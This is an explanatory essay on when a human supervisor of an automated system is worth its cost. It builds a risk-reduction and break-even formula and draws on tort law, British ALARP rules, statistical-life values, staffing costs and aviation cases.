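# When a human supervisor of an automated system is worth the cost

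## The decision and the calculation behind it

Many automated systems could run unattended, but some still have a person to watch and step in when something goes wrong. It is hard to guess which ones from the quality of the machinery. Autopilots fly airliners for most of a trip, yet airliners carry two pilots. Lifts no longer have attendants. Central banks could set interest rates with a formula, but people set them.

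Custom and law explain some of this pattern, but each case also raises the same economic question of whether the person prevents enough harm to justify the cost of the job. Answering it requires estimates of how often the machine fails, how often a person would catch the failure, how often the person causes trouble the machine alone would not have, and how much a failure costs. Depending on those numbers, a human supervisor can be very valuable or worse than useless.

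### Who counts as a supervisor

A supervisor is a person paid to watch an automated system while it runs, with the power to intervene. Sheridan's *Automation* divides supervision into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from experience. Engineers can plan and program in advance, and anyone can learn afterwards, but monitoring, diagnosing and intervening need somebody on duty, which makes the job expensive.

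A supervisor's power to intervene matters as much as their watching, because a guard who sees a fault on a screen but has no way to stop the machine can only observe it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four requirements for an effective overseer: the means to act, enough knowledge to see when to act, self-control (not being exhausted or drunk, for instance), and the motivation to do the job properly.

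Unlike a supervisor, an operator does the work, perhaps with a machine's help. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital where software highlights possible bleeding in head scans. The radiologist who reads the scans with that software is doing the task, and a senior colleague who looks out for faulty diagnoses is overseeing it. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) makes the same distinction between a system's user and its overseer. This changes the calculation because the work stops without an operator but can continue without a supervisor, at a different level of risk. One person can also fill both roles in a single shift, like a pilot who takes off by hand and then watches the autopilot.

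Auditors who check a system's work afterwards can find a pattern of errors and get the system fixed, but they cannot rescue an operation that has already gone wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes this looser kind of oversight as easy to scale up but late to detect harm to individuals. That delay may be acceptable when a mistake is reversible. For irreversible actions, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that people need to be able to intervene in real time.

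### Building the calculation

An operation is one unit of exposure to risk, such as a flight, a lift ride, a train journey or a rate decision. The harmful failure rate, q, is the chance per operation that the automation fails in a way that causes harm if nobody intervenes. With no supervisor, the chance of harm per operation is q.

Now add a supervisor. Let r be the recovery probability, the chance that this person notices such a failure and prevents the harm in time. Failures still get through with probability q × (1 − r). But the supervisor also brings a new source of harm. People sometimes override a machine that was right, or press the wrong control. Call the chance of a harm of this kind h, again per operation. The total chance of harm is now q × (1 − r) + h, and subtracting that from q gives the net risk reduction:

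Δ = q × r − h

The last term is easy to forget. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, calculate expected loss by multiplying the chance that a system fails, the chance that the failure leads to harm, and the severity of the harm. The second factor corresponds to 1 − r. They assume that harm follows only from a system failure, which amounts to setting h to zero, so extra oversight in their model can cost too much but cannot cause harm.

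There are good reasons to keep h in the calculation. Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers can introduce errors and biases. To decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, count false alarms as well as misses, along with the cost of each and the probability of a failure. Perry (2024) argues that precautions in general can expose the people they protect, or others, to new risks, and that courts and legal scholars have mostly ignored these risks. In Perry's example, a bus driver heading for a hospital can slow from fifty to thirty miles an hour at a cost of $50, which spares pedestrians $500 of expected harm. Those figures favor slowing down, but they leave out the harm that the delay could do to passengers who may need the hospital.

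To turn Δ into money, let L be the loss from one failure and N the number of operations in a year. The supervisor then prevents N × L × Δ of expected loss each year. There may be other yearly benefits, B, such as help for passengers. Against these stands C, the yearly cost of the post, which means the cost of keeping the position filled, however many people that takes. The post is worth keeping if:

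N × L × Δ + B > C

Pricing lives and calculating the cost of shifts are separate problems. The formula assumes that harm caused by the supervisor has the same price as harm caused by the machine; if the prices differ, each needs its own L. It also assumes risk neutrality, so a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing $100 million counts the same as a certain loss of $1 million.

L should include everyone's losses, even those that the company running the system never pays for. *Economic Analysis of Alternative Standards of Liability in Accident Law* gives the example of a chimney with a 1% chance of throwing a spark that does $10,000 of fire damage, which an $80 device would prevent. The expected loss is $100, so the device is worth buying no matter whose roof is at risk. But if the sparks land on the neighbour's roof and the chimney's owner does not have to pay for the damage, the owner has little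 reason to buy the device. A company can spend too little on supervision for the same reason.

### Why the margin matters

The formula counts only the risk that the supervisor removes, which may be far smaller than the total risk. The severity of a possible crash therefore isn't enough to justify the supervisor's salary, as a well-known court case about a missing attendant shows.

In January 1944 a tug's deckhand and a harbourmaster adjusted the lines of a barge, the *Anna C*, at a pier in New York. Soon afterwards the barge broke loose with five others and hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it, and it sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had left the previous afternoon. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner had a duty to take a precaution, such as keeping someone aboard, if the burden of doing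 so was less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the resulting injury. Lawyers now call this the Hand formula.

Taken literally, Hand's formula compares the cost of the attendant with the whole risk, but Hand assigned damages according to which harms an attendant could have prevented. He found that the men adjusting the lines would have ignored any protest from the attendant, so the attendant's absence did not cause the breakaway or the collision. But an attendant could have noticed the leak and called for help, and the tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat. The owner therefore bore none of the collision damage and a third of the damage from the sinking. In the terms used above, r was zero for the collision and close to one for the sinking. Hand also declined to set a general rule. The danger was greater in a storm or a crowded harbour, and the court required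 an attendant only during daylight working hours in conditions like those.

Feldman and Kim (2005), in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, illustrate the principle with numbers. In their example, an accident has a 10% chance of happening and would cost $1,000, so the expected loss is $100. A $40 precaution that halves the chance saves $50, which is the figure to compare with its cost. If somebody else could remove the risk entirely for $60, that would be worth doing at the start. Once the first precaution is in place, however, the expected loss is only $50, so spending $60 to remove it would cost more than it saves.

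The value of a supervisor therefore depends on what other protection the system has. A good alarm, an automatic brake or another supervisor leaves less for that person to prevent. *Economic Analysis of Alternative Standards of Liability in Accident Law* illustrates this with fireproof paint. The first coat costs $30 and cuts the expected loss from $100 to $10, while the second costs another $30 and removes the last $10. Spending $60 on two coats to save $100 looks worthwhile, but the second coat costs $20 more than it saves.

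A single past disaster is also weak evidence of how often failures happen. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes after installing faulty software. From that loss, Srivastava and Sah infer a 98% chance of failure each time the firm deployed software, and they estimate on that basis that stronger oversight would have cut the expected loss to about $74 million. One failed deployment does not establish a rate that high, and a lower chance of failure would reduce the expected savings from oversight in proportion.

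Average accuracy is also a poor guide to how much supervision a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%.

### An invented example

Suppose an automated system has a harmful failure once in a million operations, and each failure costs $100 million. A supervisor catches 60% of the failures but causes an equally costly harm once in ten million operations. There are no other benefits, so B is zero. Now suppose engineers make the automation ten times more reliable while r and h stay the same.

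| Per operation | Original automation | Ten times more reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful failure rate (q) | 10 in ten million | 1 in ten million |
| Harm prevented (q × r) | 6 in ten million | 0.6 in ten million |
| Supervisor-caused harm (h) | 1 in ten million | 1 in ten million |
| Net risk reduction (Δ) | 5 in ten million | −0.4 in ten million |
| Value of the supervisor (L × Δ) | $50 | −$4 |

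With the original automation, the supervisor is worth $50 per operation, or $5 million a year at 100,000 operations, so a post costing $2 million is worth funding. With the better automation, the supervisor causes more harm than they prevent. The expected net harm is $400,000 a year, not counting the cost of the post.

The post stops being worth its $2 million well before that point. Once the automation is twice as reliable as it was at first, the supervisor prevents exactly $2 million of loss a year. If the automation improves further, the post costs more than it saves, although the supervisor still makes the system safer until q falls to h / r, where Δ is zero. Here, that is one failure in six million operations.

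Real supervisors would change as the machine improved. People tend to watch a reliable machine less closely, which lowers r and brings both points nearer. Limiting what the supervisor can do might lower h and push both points further away, provided the limits do not also interfere with rescues.

### When nobody knows how much risk the supervisor removes

In the example all the numbers were given. For a real system, Δ is usually the one that is missing, and the way round this is to run the calculation backwards. Work out how large Δ would have to be for the post to pay for itself, and then ask whether a supervisor could plausibly achieve that. The break-even risk reduction is:

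Δ* = (C − B) / (N × L)

For the invented post it is $2 million divided by 100,000 × $100 million, or 2 in ten million.

This is break-even analysis, which US regulators use when they cannot put a figure on the benefits of a rule. In an example from Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022), a project has benefits of $60 million and costs of $55 million, but would also kill a thousand sea otters. The project is not worth doing if each otter is worth at least $5,000. People can judge whether an otter is worth that much without knowing its exact value.

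*The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein, 2014) discusses a harder case, a US rule requiring rear-view cameras in cars. On most reasonable assumptions, the rule's measurable costs exceeded its measurable benefits by at least $200 million. The Department of Transportation went ahead, citing benefits it had not priced, such as sparing parents the anguish of killing their own child. It did not carry out a formal break-even analysis, which would have required it to explain why those benefits were worth at least $200 million.

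Sunstein accepts that the method risks presenting a hunch as a calculation when there is nothing to compare the break-even figure with, and recommends looking for upper and lower bounds. A property company may not know what its flats will rent for, but if worse flats nearby rent for $900 a month and it needs only $800, it can go ahead. If no bounds are available, similar cases where someone has already worked out the values can help.

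Even a perfect supervisor, who caught every failure and never caused any harm, could not remove more risk than there was, so Δ cannot be larger than q. In the example, the improved automation fails once in ten million operations, but the supervisor's post would have to reduce the risk by 2 in ten million to justify its cost. The post therefore cannot be worth the cost, whatever the values of r and h. There is no equally easy lower bound on Δ, because h can be larger than q × r.

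The post is clearly worth its cost if the whole believable range of Δ is above Δ*, and clearly not if the whole range is below it. If Δ* falls within the range, the case is undecided.

The decision can be unclear because either the size or the sign of Δ is unknown. If the supervisor certainly helps but it is unclear how much, a cheaper post may settle the decision, since a lower C lowers Δ*. Cutting the cost doesn't settle it if the supervisor might be doing net harm. Doubt about the sign matters most when the post costs very little compared with N × L, because Δ* is then close to zero and the decision depends almost entirely on whether Δ is positive.

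When a case is undecided, Sunstein advises identifying the missing information and stating the conditions under which the benefits would justify the costs. In the example, with the original automation and h still at one in ten million, the supervisor is worth the cost if they catch more than 30% of harmful failures. A trial in a simulator could test whether they do.

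## Valuing the harm and costing the post

To use the break-even formula, an operator needs money values for the loss from one failure (L), the yearly cost of the post (C) and its other yearly benefits (B). Governments publish money values for deaths and injuries, and payroll records show most of the staffing cost. The other benefits are harder to price, and people who want to keep a post have a reason to exaggerate them.

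### The price of a death

Deaths make up most of the loss in many of the worst failures. Economists value them using what people will pay for a small reduction in their own chance of dying, which avoids pricing any particular person's life. Suppose 100,000 people each face a one-in-100,000 risk of death, and each would pay $142 to remove it. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and removing the risk would prevent one death on average. The value of a statistical life is then $14.2 million. British officials call the same idea the value of a prevented fatality.

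Some of the evidence for these values comes from behaviour, such as the extra pay people accept for dangerous work, and some comes from surveys. The *Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guide to appraising public spending, recommends surveys only where there is no robust evidence from behaviour, because survey answers are often biased or inconsistent. It also warns against using these values in emergencies and rescues. They are suitable for deciding whether to fund a supervisor's post, because whoever sets the budget is changing a small risk to many unknown people.

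The $14.2 million in the example is the current American figure, taken from the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) for analyses with a base year of 2025. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and the department raises it with prices and real incomes. Wages also rise over time, so anyone updating an old appraisal of a supervisor's post needs to update both L and C.

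The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, puts the cost of a fatal injury at work at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* lists £1,694,000 of this as human cost and the rest as financial cost, mostly lost output and income. At $1.30 to the pound, the total is about $2.9 million, roughly a fifth of the American value. If deaths are the only loss, a supervisor in Britain has to remove almost five times as much risk as one in the United States to justify the same cost. British transport appraisals use a separate value from the Department for Transport.

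### The rest of the loss

Most accidents that kill people also injure others. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant explosion that would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. An analyst who counted only the deaths would leave out 28% of the value of the human harm, at the example's 2003 prices. The value of preventing the explosion also includes the damage to the plant and the cost of the emergency services, evacuation and cleaning up. Disruption to people who were nowhere near an accident counts too, such as passengers whose trains cannot run while engineers repair the track.

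A company's loss is sometimes larger than society's. When Knight Capital's faulty software lost $440 million, much of that money went to the traders on the other side of its deals. For Knight's shareholders, L was $440 million. A government estimating L would leave out the money that only changed hands and count losses such as the damage to the market and the cost of clearing up.

In safety, by contrast, the employer usually bears only a small share of the harm. HSE also estimates who bears the £2,264,000 cost of a death at work, and the employer's share is £111,200, or about 5%. The person who dies and their family bear most of the rest. A supervisor who prevents £1 million of such losses a year is therefore worth about £49,000 a year to an employer who considers only its own costs, which is unlikely to cover one salary. A major accident can also damage a company's reputation and share price,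 which gives it a further reason to pay for safety. This incentive is limited, because a company can't lose more than it owns and the worst accidents may cost more.

### When the average understates a catastrophe

The formula values a small chance of a huge loss at its expected cost. Who would bear the loss determines whether removing that chance is worth paying more. A common model of risk aversion assumes that each doubling of wealth is worth the same to its owner. Under this model, a person with a small chance of losing 1% of their wealth should pay about 0.5% more than the expected loss to avoid it. They should pay 39% more if they could lose half their wealth, and 156% more if they could lose nine-tenths.

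The case for a premium over expected cost is therefore strong when a loss would ruin the people who bear it, and weak when millions of taxpayers share it. A national government can value the physical loss of one airliner at almost exactly its expected cost, but a town that depends on a single factory should add a premium for an explosion there. The value of a statistical life needs no such premium because it already reflects how much people dislike risking their own lives.

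Expected values can also mislead when harm is irreversible. Preventing such a harm today leaves people free to change their minds later, when they have better information, but the usual calculation leaves out the value of that option. Systemic failures are a different problem, because one fault may stop a thousand machines on the same day if they all run the same software. The average number of failures doesn't change, but a thousand at once can do far more than a thousand times the harm of one, because there are no spare machines and too few people to help. An analyst should then estimate L separately for the joint failure.

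Some regulators go further and give extra weight to accidents that kill many people. According to HSE, society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each, and judgments about the cost of safety should reflect this. The main objection is that the extra weight can lead to more deaths overall. Suppose a regulator counts each death in a large accident as three, and has enough money either for a supervisor who would prevent one such death a year or for a road junction that would prevent two deaths a year in ordinary accidents. It will choose the supervisor, and one more person will die each year than if it had chosen the junction.

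HSE gives disasters the extra weight because they can destroy public trust in the people who are supposed to control the risk. Losing that trust is a harm in itself, and it might also cause deaths, for instance if frightened passengers switch to a more dangerous way of travelling. But it is better to estimate these effects and add them to L than to multiply the deaths by a number that nobody can check.

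### Three rules that can disagree

Under the cost-benefit test in the previous section, a post is worth keeping if its benefits exceed its cost. Safety regulators often use stricter tests.

British law requires employers to reduce risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The leading case is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), about whether a mine's owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal held that an owner can refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. If F is the largest acceptable ratio of cost to benefit, the operator has to keep the supervisor as long as:

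C − B ≤ F × N × L × Δ

The courts have never said how large F should be, and HSE has only rules of thumb for it, not a formula. Its nuclear inspectors start from a submission to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, which proposed a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. HSE's guidance for inspectors of other major hazards, *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, gives a factor of 1 or 2 for risks that are almost low enough to ignore, rising to at least 10 for those that are barely tolerable. One justification for the bias is that the estimates are poor. According to that guidance, an estimate of how often an accident will happen may be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

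Even a factor of ten can leave very little money for a supervisor. In the checklist's chemical plant, the explosion would kill 20 people and has a one-in-100,000 chance of happening each year. Eliminating that risk for the plant's 25-year life is worth £9,283, so with a factor of ten the company might have to spend up to about £93,000, which is less than £4,000 a year.

The government-appointed Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025) reported that the way people interpret Britain's "reasonably practicable" rule encourages risk aversion and adds cost and delay. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the taskforce's final report recommended that ministers direct regulators on how to interpret the phrase. NEI Magazine's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation* reports that the government is acting on all the taskforce's recommendations and expects to finish by the end of 2027. The Office of Rail and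 Road's *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (2025) found that railway companies apply the rule inconsistently.

Under a third rule, equivalent level of safety, a new way of operating must be at least as safe as the present one, regardless of cost. If removing the supervisor is the only change, the rule allows it only if Δ is zero or negative.

The invented post from the previous section, which costs $2 million a year for 100,000 operations, shows how the three rules can give different results. Only the automation's failure rate changes from row to row in the table.

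| Failures per ten million operations | Yearly value of the risk removed | Plain cost-benefit | Gross disproportion, factor of 2 | Gross disproportion, factor of 10 | Equivalent level of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $5 million | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| 3 | $800,000 | Withdraw | Withdraw | Keep | Keep |
| 1.8 | $80,000 | Withdraw | Withdraw | Withdraw | Keep |
| 1 | −$400,000 | Withdraw | Withdraw | Withdraw | Withdraw |

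At three failures per ten million operations, the post costs two and a half times as much as the harm it prevents. It therefore fails a plain cost-benefit test, but it is justified if costs may be up to ten times the harm prevented. A rule requiring an equivalent level of safety does not consider cost, so in the third row the operator must spend $2 million a year to prevent $80,000 of harm.

The result of an equivalence test also depends on which changes the operator makes together. The original automation fails ten times in ten million operations, and with the supervisor on duty the system causes five harms per ten million. If an operator installs the better machine from the second row and withdraws the supervisor on the same day, the rate falls to three, which passes the test. If another operator installs the machine but keeps the supervisor, the rate falls to 2.2, and withdrawing the supervisor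 a year later raises it to three, which fails. Both operators end up with the same system, but only the first gets permission. Applying the test this way gives companies a reason to delay safety improvements until they can withdraw supervisors at the same time.

British practice can come close to the equivalence rule when a supervisor is already in place. HSE does not let companies use cost-benefit analysis to argue against established good practice unless the alternative is clearly at least as effective. It also expects them to relax existing controls only in exceptional cases. So if an industry's good practice includes a supervisor, showing that the post costs far more than it saves may not be enough to justify removing it.

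Plain cost-benefit analysis is the best guide to whether the post is worth its cost, as long as L includes everyone's losses. A safety factor can sensibly allow for bad estimates, but then the estimates should be realistic. An analyst who assumes a pessimistic failure rate, adds a premium for disasters and then multiplies the result by a safety factor of ten has allowed for much the same worry three times.

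### What it costs to fill the post

A year has 8,760 hours, and a full-time employee works roughly 1,700 of them after holidays, sickness and training, so staffing one post day and night takes about 5.2 people. If the rules require two supervisors at a time, it takes more than ten. Three half-hour handovers a day add about 550 hours a year, or about a third of another employee's working hours. A post that covers only a forty-hour week needs about 1.2 people.

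Besides wages, a supervisor's post costs the employer benefits, such as health insurance and paid leave, and a share of overheads. *Labor Cost Factors*, published by the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, puts average wages at American aircraft manufacturers in 2023 at $47.20 an hour and benefits at another $28.66. Overheads have historically added 50% to 100% to the combined figure. At these rates, a round-the-clock post would cost about $410,000 a year in wages, $660,000 with benefits, and between $1 million and $1.3 million with overheads.

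The FAA suggests counting only wages for a small change in hours, adding benefits if the employer has to hire people, and adding overheads for a large expansion. The cost of a new round-the-clock post includes at least wages and benefits. Since the hourly benefits include paid leave, the annual cost is these rates multiplied by the 8,760 hours in a year. Someone working from annual salaries would instead multiply by 5.2 people. The total should also include managers' time, unless the overheads already cover it.

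Training costs can be higher than expected because an employer may have to train more people than it hires. The FAA describes an airline with 2,000 pilots that has to hire 40 more. Its pilots move up by seniority, from first officer to captain and from one type of aircraft to the next, so each senior vacancy sets off a chain of promotions, and everyone who moves needs training. Hiring the 40 recruits leads to 60 training sessions if the airline has one type of aircraft and 180 if it has four. Costs like these come mostly at the start, so an analyst should spread them over the years that the employer expects to keep the staff.

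The supervisor also needs a screen, controls, and somewhere to sit. In a vehicle that may mean one less seat to sell. If the supervisor has to approve each action, everyone else waits. A million ten-second approvals a year use up almost 2,800 hours of other people's time, more than one and a half times what a full-time employee works in a year.

A supervisor who travels with the machine could also die in an accident. In the original invented example, harm still occurs five times in ten million operations with the supervisor present. If every such accident killed the supervisor, the extra expected loss at the American value would be $7.10 per operation, or $710,000 a year, which would cancel about a seventh of the benefit. A supervisor in a distant control room avoids this risk but may find it harder to help. If the job pays extra because it is dangerous, C already includes some of this loss,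 and adding all of it again would count that part twice.

### Spreading the cost over many operations

The cost per operation is the yearly cost of the post divided by the number of operations that year. A post that costs $1 million a year costs $1,000 per operation if there are a thousand operations, and $1 if there are a million. Letting one person watch several machines spreads the cost over more operations, which can change whether the supervisor is worth the cost.

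Suppose the post costs $1 million a year, each machine runs 10,000 operations a year, and the other figures are the same as in the original invented example. A supervisor who watches one machine would have to catch 110% of its failures to break even, which no amount of skill or training could achieve. If the same person watches ten machines, the cost per operation drops from $100 to $10, and the post breaks even at a recovery rate of 20%. The supervisor's recovery rate could then fall from 60% to just above 20% before the post stopped being worth its cost.

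People miss more when they have more to watch, so the operator has to find out how quickly r falls as the number of machines rises. A shared fault is especially dangerous because all ten machines may need help at once, and the supervisor may be able to rescue only one. A recovery rate from tests with single failures would be far too high in that case.

### What else a supervisor provides

Preventing accidents is only one reason to employ a person. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine roles that lawmakers might want a human to fill in an automated decision. Their definition covers anyone involved in a particular decision, not only supervisors, but the list helps check what belongs in B.

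| Role | What the person does | Where it belongs in the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fixes errors, bias and decisions that don't suit the case | Δ if this prevents a harmful failure, B if it only improves the service |
| Resilience | Takes over or stops the system in an emergency | Δ |
| Justificatory | Gives reasons for a decision | B |
| Dignitary | Treats the people affected as people | B |
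| Accountability | Answers for the result | B, but only for what the person adds |
| Stand-in | Shows that somebody has done something about the risk | Nothing, unless it reassures people |
| Friction | Slows the system down | Δ for harm prevented, with the delay in C |
| Warm body | Keeps a job | Usually nothing |
| Interface | Helps people use the system | B |

Keeping the supervisor's job usually isn't counted as a benefit, because the supervisor could be doing other useful work. The UK government tells its analysts to assume that everyone a project hires leaves another job, unless there is compelling evidence that they would otherwise not be working. Under that assumption, their pay is a cost. Crootof and colleagues warn that professionals who want to protect their jobs often argue that they are needed to correct errors. They may be right, but their argument can be tested like any other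 claim about r.

Cases that the designers did not foresee are a better reason to keep a human supervisor. *Humans in the Loop* gives the example of software that estimates the risk of a medical treatment and assumes that blood transfusions are available. A doctor would know that this assumption fails for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. If following the software would have injured the patient, the doctor has prevented a harmful failure and the benefit belongs in Δ, whereas the benefit of merely finding a more convenient treatment belongs in B.

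Help for the public is fairly easy to price because it can often be provided another way. Suppose passengers value a supervisor's help with luggage and directions at $500,000 a year, but a help desk could do the same for $200,000. Then the help justifies at most $200,000 a year of the supervisor's cost. Giving directions also takes time away from watching the machine, so a larger B may come with a smaller r.

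Reassurance is harder to value. Some people enjoy a journey more when they know somebody is watching, and that benefit is real even if the supervisor never prevents an accident. But if they want a supervisor because they think the journey will be safer, their willingness to pay includes the safety that Δ already measures. Researchers could reduce this overlap by asking people what they would pay for a supervisor who left the risk unchanged. If people are frightened because they overestimate the danger, good information might reassure them more cheaply than a supervisor would.

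Some benefits, such as the dignity of having a human decide your case, have no convincing price, but an analyst can again work backwards from the cost of the post. In the second row of the earlier table, the post costs $2 million a year and prevents $800,000 of harm, so the other benefits would have to be worth $1.2 million a year, or $12 per operation, for the post to break even. Whoever decides whether to keep the post can then judge whether the people affected would value a human presence that much.

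### Supervisors who are there to take the blame

Accountability is the most suspect item on the list, because a company may keep a supervisor mainly to have somebody to blame. Crootof and colleagues describe two terms that earlier writers used for such a person. A "liability sponge" takes on legal and moral responsibility for an accident, even with no real power to prevent it. A "moral crumple zone" takes blame that would otherwise fall on the technology or the people who designed or bought it, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver.

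One example is the *USS John S. McCain*, a US Navy destroyer that collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. Its new navigation system had been unreliable, so the captain used it in manual mode, not knowing that this removed several safeguards. The crew then moved control of the steering from one station to another without realising it. The screen showed which station was steering, but the text was too small for the helmsmen to notice. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, while nobody responsible for developing or introducing the system faced any known consequences.

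Moving the blame to an employee does not reduce the loss from an accident. It saves the company money or embarrassment by shifting the burden to somebody else, so its value to society is zero. It may even be negative, because a company that expects its staff to take the blame has less reason to fix the machine. The saving gives the company a reason to fund a useless supervisor, whereas the employer discussed earlier, who bore only 5% of the loss, had too little reason to fund a useful one.

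Accountability can still be valuable. People who suffer from a decision may want someone who can explain it, hear an appeal and put it right, and voters may want a person to answer for public decisions such as interest rates. According to Crootof and colleagues, it can be legitimate to hold a person responsible if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. A supervisor with a recovery probability close to zero lacks at least one of these. Even a capable supervisor adds only what the alternatives don't provide, so if a named executive could answer for the system just as well, nobody needs to watch it all night for that purpose.

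### Counting each benefit once

It is easy to count the same benefit twice under different names. In Michigan, a computer system accused people of unemployment fraud without any human involvement, and a later audit found that 93% of the accusations were wrong. Where a human reviewed the accusations, 44% were wrong. An analyst who credits the reviewers with preventing false accusations, and then adds separate sums for fairness, accountability and public trust, may count some of the same benefit again, because much of the unfairness consists of the false accusations themselves. The extra sums should cover only what would remain if the computer made no more mistakes than the reviewers, such as the value of being able to talk to somebody.

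A benefit belongs in B if it would remain even if the supervisor had no effect on the chance of harm. Otherwise, it is part of the prevented harm, and its value belongs in L.

Under the British rule, it also matters whether a benefit is subtracted from the cost or added to the prevented harm, because the factor multiplies only the prevented harm. HSE normally treats avoided repairs and lower running costs as savings and subtracts them from the cost. In the second row of the table, with a factor of two, suppose the supervisor also saves the company $300,000 a year in running costs. Subtracting this from the $2 million cost leaves $1.7 million, which is more than twice the $800,000 of prevented harm, so the company can withdraw the post. Adding it to the prevented harm instead gives $1.1 million, and twice that is more than $2 million, so the company would have to keep the post.

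## Measuring how much risk a supervisor removes

The net risk reduction, Δ = q × r − h, is the hardest number in the calculation to find. Accident records alone don't give q, r or h, because records made while a supervisor is on duty include only the harm that still happens, which is q × (1 − r) + h.

Suppose a system has five accidents in every ten million operations. The hypothetical supervisor from the first section would produce this record by catching six of ten harmful failures and causing one accident. A useless supervisor would produce the same record if the machine failed five times and they caught none of the failures, and so would an excellent one who caught 95 of 100. Without the supervisor, the number of accidents would rise to ten in the first case, stay at five in the second, and rise to 100 in the third.

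### Finding the failure rate

To estimate q, an analyst has to count both the failures that supervisors caught and the ones they missed, then judge how many of the interventions were necessary. One approach is to log every intervention and simulate what the machine would have done without it. Developers of driverless cars do this when a safety driver takes the wheel. The result depends on how accurate the simulation is, but it helps to separate necessary interventions from unnecessary ones.

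The estimate also has to cover everything the machine would encounter if it ran alone. If people take over for the hardest operations, the automation's record comes from the easier ones. *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023) cites observations and interviews at American Airlines in which crews had to adapt standard rules or procedures on 42% of flights because of weather, air traffic control or technical problems. Most of those flights would probably not have crashed if the crew hadn't adapted, but an aircraft without pilots would have to cope with the same problems. An analyst who counts only equipment failures will underestimate q.

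### What a rescue requires

For a rescue to succeed, the failure has to be visible, the supervisor has to be paying attention, there has to be enough time, the diagnosis has to be right, and the controls have to work. If each of these has a 90% chance, given that the earlier ones are in place, then:

r = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

A supervisor who is good at every step therefore still misses about two failures in five. Even if one step always succeeded, r would rise only to 66%. If the chance that the supervisor is paying attention falls to 45%, r drops to about 30%, where the hypothetical $2 million post just breaks even.

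In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial control rooms and cockpits, Bainbridge (1983) explains that an automatic controller can compensate for a growing fault and keep the readings normal until the fault is beyond control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

A supervisor needs time to work out what is going on before doing anything useful. Bainbridge notes that people who ran industrial plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over at once lacks that understanding. Surprise adds to the delay. In a simulator study that Sarter and colleagues describe, startled pilots were about five seconds slower to abandon a landing, whatever their age or experience. Five seconds may not matter in a chemical plant that can be left alone for several minutes. But Bainbridge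 concluded that only an automatic response can handle failures that develop within seconds, and that nobody should build the plant if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

Multiplying the steps also assumes that nothing disables the machine and the human together. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, unreliable airspeed data disconnected the autopilot and left the pilots without a trustworthy speed reading just as they had to take over. The aircraft stalled, and they did not recover it. On Tuninter Flight 1153 in 2005, fuel gauges designed for a smaller model of aircraft showed plenty of fuel after the tanks had run dry, so the crew had no warning before both engines stopped. Of the 39 people on board, 16 died.

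Common causes like these may account for a small share of failures at first but can become important as engineers fix everything else. Suppose that nine of every ten harmful failures are ordinary faults, of which the supervisor catches 59%, and that the tenth also disables the supervisor. The overall r is 53%. If engineers then eliminate eight of the nine ordinary faults, half of the remaining failures disable the supervisor and r falls to about 30%, although the supervisor is otherwise as alert and skilful as before.

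A person and a machine, or two people, can also fail on the same cases because both find them hard. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* reports that in Danish breast screening, the first radiologist to read each scan caught 63.7% of cancers. Adding a second radiologist, and arbitration when the two disagreed, raised this to 73.9%. If the second reader had also caught 63.7% of the cancers the first one missed, and arbitration had kept every correct finding, the pair would have caught about 87%. The second check actually recovered only 28% of the first reader's misses. Similarly, a supervisor's average accuracy may be much higher than r, which measures how often the supervisor succeeds in cases where the machine has failed.

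### Why supervisors catch less as machines improve

Bainbridge's paper describes the irony that engineers automate a task because people do it badly, and then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. That person has less practice, less knowledge of the current situation and less reason to pay attention than when they did the whole job. Taking over also calls for more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their supervisors get the least practice.

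If the computer is better at the task than its supervisor, the supervisor also can't check its decisions by making them again, since they would decide worse or too slowly. Bainbridge argues that they can at most judge whether a decision looks acceptable, and it is unclear why their opinion should count if the company bought the computer because human judgment was inadequate. This objection is weaker when failures are obvious, since even a passenger who could never fly a plane can see that it is heading for a mountain.

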